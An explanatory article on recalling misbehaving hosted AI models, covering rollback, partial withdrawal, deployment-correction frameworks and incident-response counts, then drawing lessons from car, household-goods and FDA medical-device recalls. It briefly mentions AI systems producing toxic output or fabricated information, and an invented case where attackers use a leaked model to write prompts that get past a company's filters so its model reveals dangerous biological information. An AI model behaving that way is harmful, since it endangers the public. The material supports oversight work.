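# Partial withdrawal and recall of misbehaving AI systems

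## What it means to recall a model that runs on the provider's servers

When an AI system in public use misbehaves, for example by giving dangerous advice or producing images it should refuse to make, its provider (the organisation that develops the model and offers access to it) may have to withdraw some or all of it. The response can range from a small repair to a complete shutdown. Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety, where manufacturers have long recalled cars, medicines and kitchen appliances.

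Early cases were simple. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta removed Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days because its output included made-up information. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. A model that has been on sale for a year is harder to withdraw because many products may depend on it.

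### What a provider can switch off

A single chatbot model can be available through several routes, each called a surface. People might use it through a phone app or a website. Software developers use it through a programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. A cloud company resells access to its business customers, and a partner builds the model into a word processor, with a button that summarises the page. The partner is a deployer, a business that uses the provider's model in its own product or work.

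The same model may run on all five surfaces, but the provider can still withdraw it in parts. It can replace the newest version with the previous one, which is called a rollback. It can disable one function, such as image generation, everywhere. It can disable the partner's button but keep the app running, or cut off free accounts but keep serving paid ones. It can block a whole country, as OpenAI did with Italy in 2023. It can also combine these restrictions, for example by disabling image generation only for free users of the website in one country.

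A provider can sometimes fix a misbehaving chatbot without changing the model. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a fix may change the chatbot's standing instructions, filters, stored memories of earlier conversations, or permissions to use tools such as a web browser. Some failures require the provider to quarantine particular memories, while others require it to retrain the model.

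When a model is offered through a reseller, a company other than the provider may be able to cut off access. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that apply while a model is running, recommends that cloud platforms have procedures to slow access, suspend a single customer or workspace, retire one version with notice, and, as a last resort, close the platform. Google's cloud service Vertex AI has special terms for granting and revoking consent to use certain models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

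### How this differs from recalling a toaster

A hosted model runs on servers under the provider's control, so one change by the provider reaches every hosted copy, whether or not anyone reads the recall notice. A company that recalls a toaster, by contrast, has to find the owners, get them to read a letter and persuade them to send the toaster back.

The provider's power to shut off a model also takes a choice away from the user. The owner of a faulty toaster can ignore the recall letter and keep using it, at some risk, but a product that calls on a suspended model stops working. In some industries, O'Brien and colleagues warn, a shutdown could itself cause deaths or serious economic damage. Even a mild correction can disrupt a product. If the provider shortens the text that the model will accept, every request over the new limit fails. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want providers and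 customers in safety-critical fields to agree on a fallback in advance, which might be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

Copies that other people hold are harder to recall. A partner or cloud host may keep the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, on its own machines, so the correction depends on what the contract obliges the partner to do. If the provider has published the weights for anyone to download, or a thief has copied them, the provider cannot shut those copies down. The framework in *Deployment corrections* leaves out open models for this reason.

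Stopping a system also does not undo what it has already done. Repairing a faulty toaster resolves the problem, but an AI system's outputs can persist in records, habits and decisions after the system is withdrawn. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) studies these lasting effects. Its best-documented case is from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, when the algorithm was no longer in use, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payment. The evidence from other cases is thin. Amazon dropped a hiring tool that marked down women's applications, but Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows whether seeing its scores changed how recruiters judged people afterwards.

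### The first detailed framework

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, produced the first detailed framework for what to do after a dangerous model has been released. Very little public work addressed this at the time. The framework focuses mainly on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of its tools also suit lesser failures. It sorts these tools into five kinds.

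| Kind of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups; keep access only for an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the requests per hour, the number of users or the number of applications built on the model |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter outputs; shorten the text the model can take in; stop customers from retraining it |
| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications; cut off access to the web and other tools |
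| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market, alone or with earlier versions; cut the power; destroy the model; bar its return until an independent review |

A provider can combine these measures, and the authors advise a low threshold for gentle ones and a high threshold for severe ones, as much because of incentives as safety. A company whose only option is a full shutdown will hesitate to use it, because it stands to lose money, reputation and customers, perhaps to a less careful rival. It may act sooner if it has a milder option.

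Two of their invented cases suggest that a partial withdrawal is enough when attackers can't get around it. In one, a company has raised the number of requests that users may send per hour, and somebody uses the extra capacity to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, and lifts it some months later. In the other, outsiders use a leaked rival model to write attacks that get past a company's filters, and the company's model starts to reveal dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping its trusted customers connected, but removes the model for everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

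The framework then has four stages. To prepare, the provider works out what could go wrong, writes down the thresholds for action, settles who may decide, and puts its right to restrict the model into customers' contracts. In a third invented case, the trouble starts at one in the morning while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team shuts the model down because the plan gives them the authority to do so.

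The next stage is monitoring, where the difficulty is false alarms. If there are too many, staff stop taking them seriously or the company withdraws a model unnecessarily. In the execution stage, the provider contains the damage and then removes its cause, which may take much longer. During this stage, it also alerts the authorities and moves safety-critical customers to their fallbacks. In the recovery stage, the provider tests the repair, restores service, reviews what happened, and notifies customers, with refunds or credits where they are due. The paper again proposes ranking customers, so that a mental health service is notified before a hobbyist.

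All of this advice comes from cybersecurity practice, and its examples are fictional. In 2023 there was hardly any record of AI shutdowns to draw on.

Later work has developed parts of the scheme and disputed others. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adopts the corrections as the layer of defence that follows release. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) includes preparations for a rapid rollback. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that the institutional side was ahead of the engineering, which still needed ways to shut a model down with less disruption to the services that rely on it. It also notes that corrections that alter or remove a model conflict with the needs of researchers, who need the model unchanged to repeat an experiment.

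The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) says that response plans should cover the whole supply chain and include contact details for downstream businesses. The chip maker NVIDIA's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists reducing access, reverting to an earlier version and discontinuation as possible responses to misuse, and calls for regular drills.

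### Whether switching off a chatbot counts as a recall

The word "recall" has no single settled meaning. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), in *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?*, reviewed about 500 documents from academics, industry and governments, interviewed 25 practitioners and examined ten sets of recall data. They found that researchers use different terms for the same thing and also apply the same term to different things. Some treat a recall as a misfortune that happens to a firm, and others as a decision the firm makes. Much of the confusion comes from the law, because each country and each class of product has its own rules. EU law, for example, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Firms add to the confusion by preferring softer words.

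Their own definition of a recall is any action an organisation takes, under orders or by choice, to stop people using consumer goods that are unsafe or break the rules. A software update can therefore be a recall if it fixes a safety defect, even though no product is returned. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, disagrees and has called the word "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for such updates.

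A chatbot fits the definition less well than a car does. Astvansh and colleagues apply the term only to goods, and cite a staff member of the US consumer product regulator who told them that "a service cannot be recalled". They also exclude parts that one organisation supplies to another for use in its products. The model behind the word processor's button seems to be excluded both as a service and as a supplied part.

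Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* defines a recall by its purpose. It adapts an international standard for consumer recalls to AI, and it allows recalls by remote deactivation, patches, rollbacks and restrictions on access. Under the guidance, the organisation should keep track of every instance of the system in use, where it runs and whom it affects, and afterwards check that the correction reached each instance.

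The broad sense is more useful for hosted models, because the aim is the same as in recalling a toaster, and so are the questions of whom to tell and whether the fix worked. But it can hide a legal difference that the narrow sense captures. Where the law recognises a recall, it attaches duties and penalties, and a company that merely "updates its service" may face neither. The label also matters to the public, since consumers are less likely to read an "advisory" than a "recall notice", as Astvansh and colleagues report from the US regulator's work.

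### What companies do after an incident

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available count of responses to AI incidents. It covers 1,060 incidents recorded before December 2024 in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI failures and controversies. The most common response was a public statement by the responsible party, such as an apology or a denial, in 541 cases (51%). Removal of content or recall of a product followed in 121 cases (11%), a change to the system's design in 112 (11%), compensation in 65 (6%), and discontinuation of a product or feature in 47 (4%).

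A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, did most of the sorting behind these figures. On a sample of 200 incidents that people had also labelled, it got 87% of the actions right, so the smaller counts are rough. The 121 removals include both Tesla's recall of about 50,000 cars and the deletion of children's photographs from training data, so the total doesn't show how often a company switched a model off. The study's table lists removals under "reform", but its text lists them under "remedy". The percentages support the table, since 28% of cases involved some reform and the other three kinds of reform could account for at most 22%. The finding that only 15% of cases brought any remedy therefore seems to leave out recalls.

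Most of the repository comes from news reports, so if a provider repairs a model on its servers without announcing it, the repair may never appear there. This is a serious gap for hosted models because such repairs are so easy to make.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found a much lower rate of public responses in *From Incidents to Insights*. Of the 962 incidents they examined in a different collection, the AI Incident Database, 48 were tagged with an official response. Since the database's editors began tagging in 2023, the rate for new incidents has been 5.8%. The gap between these results and the 51% figure is probably due more to how the studies counted responses than to how companies behaved. Xiao and colleagues included any public statement in the coverage, while Richards and colleagues relied on the editors' tags for direct acknowledgements by a developer or deployer.

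Both samples are also becoming outdated. By September 2026 the two databases together held 2,872 incidents, excluding duplicates, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), and the OECD's monitor of news reports added another 6,129.

### Four measures and a test

Counts like these show only that a company acted. Measures for comparing responses include scope, speed and notice. Scope is which versions, functions and surfaces the provider switched off, and for which users and countries. Speed is the time from the first sign of failure to the correction. Where the dates allow it, it is worth separating how long the provider took to detect the failure from how long it took to act. Notice covers whom the provider told, when and how plainly, including any interim notice, which is a warning sent before the remedy is ready.

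Completion measures how far a correction has reached. For cars, it is the share of affected vehicles still in use that have been repaired. Astvansh and colleagues found only two regulators, both American, that collect data on the progress of recalls. For a hosted model, completion can reach nearly 100% within hours on the services the provider controls. That figure makes the recall look more complete than it may be, because it leaves out copies on other people's machines, which may not have been corrected.

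A test for restoring service sets out what the provider must show, and to whom, before it switches the model or function back on. O'Brien and colleagues call for extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors, and for an extremely high bar if a model has proved capable of catastrophe. They do not say what would meet that bar. They list the requirements for returning a model to service among their open questions, along with what a company should do if it cannot fix the fault.

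## Car recalls: how speed and notice affect the share of cars repaired

American carmakers must report how many cars they repair in each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which handled 1,000 recalls in 2023, covering more than 39 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. Few other corrections leave a public record of how much of the problem they fixed. Researchers have used the recall records to study why some recalls get nearly every car repaired and others fewer than half.

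### From defect report to repair count

A recall starts when a manufacturer or the regulator, NHTSA, decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard (NHTSA, *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*, 2025). The manufacturer has five working days to notify NHTSA of a defect, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. In its notice, the manufacturer identifies the vehicles, describes the danger and explains how it plans to fix the fault for free.

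The manufacturer must write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of filing that report. If the repair is not ready by then, it sends an interim notice, followed by a second letter once the repair is available. The owner then takes the car to a dealer, though no federal law requires private owners to do so.

The manufacturer reports every quarter for the next two years, then annually for three more. It states how many cars dealers have repaired, how many they inspected and found not to need repair, how many were exported, stolen or scrapped, and how many owners it could not reach. NHTSA compares the results with a forecast. If a recall is falling behind, the agency can ask the manufacturer to write to the owners again.

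Recalls can be delayed at several points. A manufacturer may take months to decide that a problem it knows about is a defect. It may then take the full 60 days it is allowed before writing to owners. If parts are scarce, the repair may come long after the letter.

### The completion rate

NHTSA measures the result of a recall with this formula:

Completion rate = 100 × cars remedied ÷ (cars recalled − cars exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

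Cars that a dealer inspected and found sound count as remedied, and so do cars that went back into stock. NHTSA calculates the combined rate for several recalls by dividing the total number of cars remedied by the total number recalled, so a large recall counts for more than a small one. For example, one Fiat Chrysler recall in 2020 covered roughly 700 cars and remedied 100% of them, while another covered roughly 3,000 and remedied 86%. Together, they remedied 700 + 2,580 = 3,280 of 3,700 cars, or 89%. A plain average of the two percentages would be 93%.

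Because the formula takes scrapped cars out of the total, the rate can rise without any more repairs. Suppose a manufacturer recalls 1,000 old cars and dealers repair 500 of them, a rate of 50%. If owners then scrap 300 of the unrepaired cars, the rate becomes 500 out of 700, or 71%. The higher rate is a fair measure of the danger left on the road, but the increase is not evidence that the recall letters worked.

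The reported share of cars repaired also depends on when the count starts. NHTSA uses the fifth quarterly report after the repair becomes available, about 15 months later. If parts take a year to arrive, the measure leaves out that year, even though owners were driving defective cars.

### Manufacturer, age and delay

By that fifth quarter, dealers had repaired 62.1% of the cars that the major manufacturers recalled from 2018 to 2022. To find out what affects the rate, NHTSA analysed 3,297 recalls from 2010 to 2022 and tested 13 possible factors, including the faulty component, the size of the recall, and whether the description of the risk contained words such as "fire" or "death". The best predictors were the manufacturer, the age of the oldest car in the recall, and the time between the defect report and the day owners heard that a repair was available.

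Subaru averaged a repair rate of more than 80%, and BMW averaged 49.0%. These averages are hard to compare because manufacturers recall different sorts of car for different faults. Mercedes-Benz, for example, reached 70.2% in its ordinary recalls but 12.2% in those for airbags made by Takata, whose defective inflators led to the largest car recall in American history. NHTSA finds it difficult to conclude that any manufacturer truly did better than another.

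The age of the cars has the clearest effect on the share repaired. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2021) covers recalls from 2014 to 2018. The share repaired was 79% where the oldest car in the recall was no more than three years old, 62% where it was four to nine, and 45% where it was ten or more. For recalls from 2018 to 2022, the 2025 report lists 84% for the youngest group, 34% for the middle group and 63% for the oldest. The last two figures are almost certainly swapped, because the report also states that rates fall with age.

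In the 2021 report, each extra year in the age of the oldest car in a recall lowers the completion odds by 23%. These odds are the percentage of cars repaired divided by the percentage not repaired. Honda's recall of cars at least 14 years old had a 62% repair rate, which gives odds of 62 ÷ 38, or about 1.6. If the cars had been a year older, the expected odds would have been 1.6 × 0.77, or about 1.2, which is a repair rate of 55%. By the same arithmetic, five extra years would lower a repair rate of 80% to about 52%.

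A car's age partly reflects other factors that affect whether it gets repaired. New cars return to the dealer for servicing under warranty, and the dealer knows who bought them. Older cars have often changed hands, and their owners tend to be poorer. NHTSA cannot tell how much of the effect of age is due to the car and how much to its owner.

The figures on delay are the most relevant to a company deciding when to announce a fault. About 80% of cars were repaired when owners heard within 60 days that a repair was available, compared with about 50% when the repair took a year to become available. The slow recalls had just as many months to reach owners once the repair was ready, so lack of time does not explain the gap. Frustration may explain some of it. Studies that GAO reviewed found that owners who face parts shortages become annoyed or stop caring, and a consumer safety group told GAO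 the same.

Even so, the slow recalls differed from the fast ones in other ways. The 80% and 50% figures are raw averages, not adjusted for the age of the cars, and some Takata recalls involved both old cars and a shortage of parts. NHTSA's model accounts for age and manufacturer, but it predicts a rate for each of 3,024 combinations of the three factors instead of estimating a separate effect for delay.

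The figures also do not show whether an interim notice helps. A letter that describes a danger but offers no repair might make owners careful, or it might make them stop expecting recall letters to lead to a repair. The law requires an interim notice whenever the repair is late, so the effect of the notice cannot be separated from that of the wait. In Germany, by contrast, manufacturers must confirm that parts are available before they start a recall campaign. Owners then get a letter they can act on, but presumably they also drive for longer without knowing about the fault.

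The model's predictions came within ten percentage points of the true repair rate for only 61% of recalls. NHTSA has no data on owners' incomes, how serious they think the fault is or what the repair would normally cost. It also can't verify the repair counts that manufacturers send. For each recall, it has only the age of the oldest car, so a recall of 100,000 cars from 2014 and 2015 could consist almost entirely of cars from either year.

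### Why manufacturers recall late

All these figures start from the day the manufacturer reports the defect. The time before that is harder to study because it depends on when somebody inside the company first knew.

*Before It's Too Late*, a study of recall delays, uses a mathematical model of a manufacturer that cares only about profit and decides how hard to investigate a possible defect and when to recall. Sales follow a Bass diffusion model, a standard description of how a new product spreads from its first buyers to the people who copy them. In the model, the manufacturer has more reason to delay when it notices the defect early, and when publicity would do more damage to sales. Data from the car industry supported the model's implications. Early discovery probably encourages delay because most of the product's sales still lie ahead, so the manufacturer has more to lose, even though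 this is also when a recall could prevent the most harm.

In a paper in the *Journal of Industrial Economics and Business*, Yong-Kyun Bae tested whether the regulator's investigations remove manufacturers' incentive to delay recalls, using a regression suited to counts, such as numbers of days. In general, manufacturers delayed longer when the defect was more dangerous, in both voluntary and forced recalls. The delay lasted only until the regulator opened an investigation. Bae's explanation is that a manufacturer can't be sure beforehand that an investigation will happen or end in a recall, but once one begins, it often leads to a forced recall.

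Part of this may have an innocent explanation: a dangerous defect may also be complicated, and engineers need time to find its cause. One of Bae's results is consistent with that. After the regulator opened an investigation, the time to a recall was shorter for less dangerous defects but longer for defects that could kill.

The age effect gives a rough estimate of how much such delay lowers the repair rate. If a manufacturer waits a year before recalling, its cars are a year older. If age causes the fall in repairs, an expected rate of 80% would drop to about 75%. Any accidents during that year would be an additional harm.

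Household goods show a similar pattern. *Product recall effectiveness and consumers’ participation in corrective actions* (Raithel, Hock and Mafael, 2023) analysed 217 recalls overseen by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. Consumers were less likely to take part if the product had been on sale for longer before the recall. After controlling for price, the number of units and other factors, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of selling time was associated with a participation rate about 11 percentage points lower. Units sold years ago are harder to trace. But a long time on sale doesn't prove that the company stalled, because some defects take years to appear.

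### The Takata recalls

GAO's review lists five main influences on whether owners respond to a recall: convenience, how dangerous they think the fault is, whether they know about the recall, the supply of parts, and the age of the car. The review drew on ten years of literature and interviews with 27 organisations, including eight manufacturers. It agrees with NHTSA's analysis on age and late repairs, and also covers owners' reasons for responding or not, which NHTSA's data leave out.

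The Takata recalls combined nearly all of these factors. Takata's airbag inflators could explode and throw metal fragments into the car. In the United States they have killed 27 people and injured more than 400, and the recall grew to 67 million airbags in cars from 19 manufacturers. Many of the cars were old, and replacement parts were scarce. In 2015 NHTSA began setting the order of repairs, giving priority to the cars at greatest risk, such as older ones in hot and humid places. An independent monitor helped oversee the work until December 2020.

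Manufacturers had to do far more than send a letter, so they contacted owners at least monthly by certified mail, postcard, email, telephone and social media. The messages were in English and Spanish, and in other languages where needed, and used pictures to show the danger. Owners could get a loan car or free towing, or have a mechanic come to their home. State vehicle departments, insurers and independent garages helped find owners and persuade them to get the repair. GAO credits these measures, among others, with a completion rate of almost 80%.

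That is a good result for old cars, but it doesn't show what the monthly contact achieved, because the contact overlapped with home repairs, loan cars and help from other organisations. The supply of parts was also improving over the same years, and the deaths received more news coverage than most recalls get. Owners also had more time to get the repair, since the Takata campaigns ran for years and the usual figure is measured after about 15 months. In some of the older Takata recalls, up to 30% of the cars counted as unreachable, for reasons including export and scrapping. If the 80% leaves those cars out, as the standard formula does, it is partly a result of counting fewer cars.

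NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a study that Congress required, collects results from smaller trials within the Takata campaigns.

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Letters from state vehicle departments | Repair rates two to three times those from manufacturers' notices alone |
| About 37,000 emails from a toll-road operator to its account holders | Completion rates eight to ten times those of other outreach |
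| Message sent jointly by a manufacturer and an insurer | Completion rate 350% higher than with the manufacturer's usual messages |
| Payments to independent garages for sending owners to a dealer | Completion rates almost doubled |
| Repairs at a car auction | About 90% of the cars with open recalls repaired |

These results agree, but the ratios are hard to interpret because NHTSA does not give the starting rates. A tenfold rise from 0.5% would be only 5%. The groups may also have differed from the start. A driver with a toll account has a working email address and uses the car, while an owner who ignored five letters may have sold it. Some manufacturers found that cars with a telephone number on file had twice the completion rate of cars without one. The calls may have worked, or the owners with a number on file may simply have been easier to find.

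Under a later, larger grant programme, four states notified owners of 9.5 million open recalls, and dealers carried out nearly 2 million of the repairs, or about 21%, during the programmes. This figure has the same weakness as the earlier one, because some of the owners who got repairs would have gone to the dealer anyway.

Australia achieved a much higher completion rate by leaving owners less choice. It temporarily banned the registration of cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and completion reached 99.9%. NHTSA warns that such a rule in the United States would fall hardest on poorer households and people with no other transport.

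### Which notices reach people, and which ones work

The standard recall letter often doesn't reach the car's owner. One manufacturer found that around 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. Addresses come from state registration records, and in older recalls up to 30% of the unrepaired cars change owner or address every year. Canvassers who went door to door in one trial found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong.

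Car owners have long complained that recall notices don't reach them. Heisler and Bernstein surveyed owners in 25 recalls for *Study to Determine Why Vehicle Owners Respond to or Ignore Recall Notifications* (1980). Most of those who had not responded said they had received no notice, or showed little interest. Some insisted that their cars had already been repaired, so the manufacturers' records may also have been wrong.

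General publicity can reach people whose addresses are out of date. In 2016 NHTSA launched "Safe Cars Save Lives", a national campaign of search and display advertisements that sent people to a web page where they could look up their car. In *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age*, Pagiavlas, Kalaignanam and colleagues (2021) estimated its effect by taking 296 recalls that were active both before and after the launch and comparing the number of repairs with the number expected without the campaign. The campaign added an average of 20,712 repaired cars per recall in its first four quarters, excluding airbag recalls, where the gain was larger.

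The campaign worked better for recalls with more press coverage and for older cars, and worse where the repair took a long time. The finding on older cars fits the problem with addresses, since their owners had the most to gain from notices that did not rely on the mail. The campaign was national, so there was no American comparison group, and the result depends on how well the researchers predicted what would have happened without it. The result is still stronger evidence than the Takata trials because it is based on a large set of recalls and an explicit estimate of that alternative.

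Direct contact works better than advertising when the seller knows whom to contact. The European Commission's *Behavioural Study on Strategies to Maximise the Effectiveness of Product Recalls* (2021) surveyed 10,013 people in ten countries and ran online experiments with them. Participants were considerably more likely to look at and act on a recall notice addressed to them than a general advertisement. The study estimated that injuries from recalled products people still had cost about €378 million across the EU in 2019. Based on what people did in an experiment, it projected that direct contact could have saved €73 million of that.

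Wording has a smaller effect, at least in experiments. Britain's business department, then called BEIS, tested four versions of a letter about a fictional recall on 3,024 people: a plain letter, one with a picture of the danger, one with the next steps in bullet points, and a personalised one. BEIS's *Insights into product recall effectiveness* (2020) reports no difference in how likely people said they were to respond, or in how many asked for more information. However, people who saw the letter with bullet points expected to respond sooner than those who saw the plain letter. In a separate test, people who saw the word "voluntary" thought it less dangerous to keep using the product. Companies like the word because it suggests that they acted without orders, but customers may take it to mean that the repair is optional.

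*Vehicle Owners' Corrective Behaviour in American Automobile Recalls* (Bae, 2023) found that owners respond more actively to riskier defects, particularly when the recall letter contains alerting words. In NHTSA's model, however, words such as "death" and "fire" in the risk description were not among the best predictors of repair rates. The two results may be compatible, because NHTSA was looking for the best predictors across all recalls, and a word can have a real effect that is small compared with the effect of age. Alerting words also tend to appear in letters about dangerous defects, so it is hard to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the danger itself.

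The Takata monitor's interviews suggest why plain language could matter. Many owners who had read that their airbag was defective thought it might not inflate, or that they would be safe with a seatbelt on, and didn't realize it could explode. The monitor found "kill" and "explode" more effective than "defective" or "faulty". Owners also distrusted letters that looked like mass mailings, which they took for sales tricks or fraud. This may be why a letter from the state vehicle department did so well.

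Repeating a notice risks notice fatigue, in which people who receive too many warnings stop reading them. But in the monitor's research, focus groups recommended weekly contact about an urgent danger, and two-thirds of survey respondents preferred several notices a month. Still, owners who had received several notices and done nothing often could not remember getting any, so more letters of the same kind might not have helped them. NHTSA concludes that repeated contact through several channels works much better than a single letter, but that comparison changes both the number and the kind of messages. Measuring fatigue would require sending randomly chosen owners different numbers of notices and counting the repairs, and NHTSA reports no such trial. It says that recall research lacks the scientific literature on communication that exists for smoking or seatbelts.

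Owners may also be convinced by a notice and still leave their cars unrepaired. In a 2018 survey by the monitor, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair, and only half were willing to travel as far as ten miles for it.

### Household goods, where the seller has no list

Cars are a favourable case for recalls because every state keeps a register of car owners, while no similar register exists for toasters or toys. Raithel and colleagues cite a Consumer Product Safety Commission figure of only 6% for participation in its recalls. For household electrical goods in Britain, Electrical Safety First's *Consumer voices on product recall* (2014) puts the usual level at 10% to 20%.

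The gap between 6% and 62% exaggerates the difference in safety. An owner who reads about a dangerous toy and throws it away has removed the danger but isn't counted. A cheap product may also have been thrown away years before the recall. Even so, most of the difficulty sellers have in reaching owners is real. The European Commission found that only the car industry systematically contacts owners directly, and that few kinds of product have a registration scheme. Where a scheme exists, buyers forget to register or fear that the company will use their details for marketing. They were considerably more likely to register at the till than afterwards.

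In Raithel and colleagues' data, the remedy also affected participation. A full remedy, such as a free repair, an exchange or a refund, raised it by an average of 11.4 percentage points over a partial one, such as a kit for customers to fit themselves. The advantage was greater for companies with a high reputation and disappeared for those with a low one. Companies chose whether to share their participation figures, which could have distorted the sample. The researchers corrected for this statistically and ran two experiments, which supported the main findings.

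### What should carry over to hosted AI

Much of this research explains why owners do not take recalled cars to a garage. The age of the car, the length of the repair, the distance to the dealer and the offer of a loan car all matter because the owner has to give up time. These findings do not apply when a provider replaces a faulty model on its own servers, because users do not have to do anything. Car recalls are beginning to work this way too. NHTSA officials told GAO that recalls carried out by remote software update have very high completion rates because owners have to do so little. The drop from 80% to 50% when a repair is late therefore does not predict what would happen with a hosted model.

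The drop could recur wherever a correction leaves work for somebody else. Suppose a provider discovers that a model has been getting drug doses wrong. The provider can correct the model in an afternoon, but a clinic that filed the model's summaries has to go back and check them. A software company whose product requests the withdrawn version by name may have to rewrite part of its code. These tasks are more like garage visits, so the provider should expect many customers to put them off. The car research suggests keeping the work short, listing the steps and having the replacement ready when the notice goes out.

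The lesson about contact details applies to AI with little change. A provider has an email address for most account holders, so it can reach them more easily than a carmaker relying on registration records can reach car owners. But like the toaster maker, it usually has no address for people who use its model through another company's product. Only the deployer can write to them. Letters from vehicle departments and insurers have worked well, which suggests that a message from an organisation the user already deals with may even work better than one from the provider, though nobody has tested this for AI.

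Interim notices have a different role when the provider can stop the fault itself. A carmaker waiting for parts can only warn owners, but an AI provider waiting for a corrected model can switch off the dangerous function in the meantime. Early notice is still useful to a deployer, who may need time to bring in a fallback, but less useful to an occasional user who has nothing to change. The evidence on notice fatigue is weak, but it gives some reason to send repeated messages only to people who still have something to do.

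The findings on late recalls may transfer best, because they concern the company's incentives and do not depend on customers acting. Like a carmaker, a provider that finds a serious fault soon after launch has most of its expected sales ahead of it, which may give it a reason to delay. The comparison is imperfect because a carmaker pays for parts and labour on every car, while a small correction to a hosted model may cost little. But suspending a model is expensive, and a provider can often make a small correction without announcing it. Bae's results suggest that outside investigation removes some of the delay. Carmakers at least work under a rule that sets a public deadline once they determine that a defect exists.

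The completion formula leaves out exported cars, although one with a bad airbag is still dangerous to whoever drives it. Similarly, a provider's count may leave out copies of a model that others hold.

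## US medical recalls and EU rules: grading scope, urgency and notice

American carmakers get the same 60 days to write to owners whether or not a defect could kill someone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees food, medicines and medical devices, grades each recall by how dangerous the product is. The grade affects how far the recall reaches and how urgently the company should announce it. The European Union has stricter rules on the wording of recall notices. Since August 2026, its executive, the European Commission, has been able to have a general-purpose AI model taken off the market.

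### How the FDA grades a recall

*21 CFR Part 7* sets out the FDA's recall procedure, mostly as guidance, because most recalls are voluntary. A company that finds a fault removes or corrects the product and tells the agency. In urgent cases the FDA itself requests the recall, and if the company refuses, the agency can go to court to have the goods seized. A recall does not always remove the product, since a correction can be a repair, a new label or extra monitoring of patients. If the violation is minor, the FDA calls the action a "market withdrawal" and leaves it out of its public list of recalls.

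A committee of FDA scientists evaluates the hazard by considering whether the product has already hurt anyone, how likely and serious further harm is, and which groups, such as children or surgical patients, face the most danger. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* gives the committee two working days, unless it needs more information, and the agency normally assigns a class within another two. If reports of injuries keep arriving, the committee meets regularly to reconsider. The company can act before the FDA assigns a class.

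| Class | Hazard | Usual recall depth |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health | Consumer or user |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | Retailer |
| III | Harm to health unlikely | Wholesaler |

Each recall depth includes the levels above it, so a recall to users also covers shops and wholesalers. Matching depth to class is only a general rule. Whoever plans the recall also considers how easily people can identify the product, whether they would notice the fault themselves, how much of the product remains unused, and whether patients can do without it. If patients cannot do without a faulty device, it may stay in use while the company prepares a correction.

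The company writes to its direct customers, who pass the notice on to anyone they supplied. The letter should be brief, identify the product precisely, explain the hazard, tell the reader what to do and offer an easy way to reply. It should leave out promotional material and any qualification that distracts from the message. For Class I and II recalls, the company should mark both the letter and the envelope "urgent". The company should write again to customers who do not respond.

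A public warning is a separate step, which the FDA reserves for urgent situations where other ways of stopping people from using the product seem inadequate. The agency can aim the warning at doctors or hospitals instead of the general public. It also publishes a weekly list of recalls, but it deliberately delays entries for certain drugs and devices when it thinks that publicity could cause patients harmful anxiety and that they need to talk to their doctors first.

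The company then runs an effectiveness check, asking recipients whether they got the notice and acted on it. It contacts every recipient at level A, between 10% and 100% at level B, 10% at level C, 2% at level D, and none at level E. A small sample can give a good estimate of how many recipients acted, but it does not identify most of those who did not.

During a recall, the FDA asks the company, under *21 CFR 7.53*, to report how many customers it has notified, how many replied, how many products it has recovered or corrected, and what the checks found. The recall is "completed" when the company has recovered all the products it reasonably could or has finished its corrections. It is "terminated" only when the FDA agrees that the company has made all reasonable efforts, so a recall can be completed and terminated without reaching every product.

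### Recalls of two heart monitors

The Zio AT is a patch that records a patient's heartbeat for up to 14 days and sends the data through a wireless device to analysis software. Its manufacturer, iRhythm, describes the software as a deep-learning algorithm, and in a warning letter the FDA (2023) treated it as part of the medical device.

iRhythm began a recall on 28 September 2022. The FDA put it in Class II, and RegDataLab's *Z-0183-2023 Class II Ongoing* (2022) lists 1,443 units. The recall concerned two problems. Clinics received alerts about dangerous heart rhythms only after somebody had completed the patient's registration, and the patch had a limit of 100 transmissions for episodes with symptoms and 500 for those without. A patient could therefore go on wearing a patch that had stopped sending some of its data. The recall updated the manual and an information pamphlet, so the correction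 consisted of telling users about these limits. The deep-learning algorithm was not the problem, since an algorithm can't analyse data that never reaches it.

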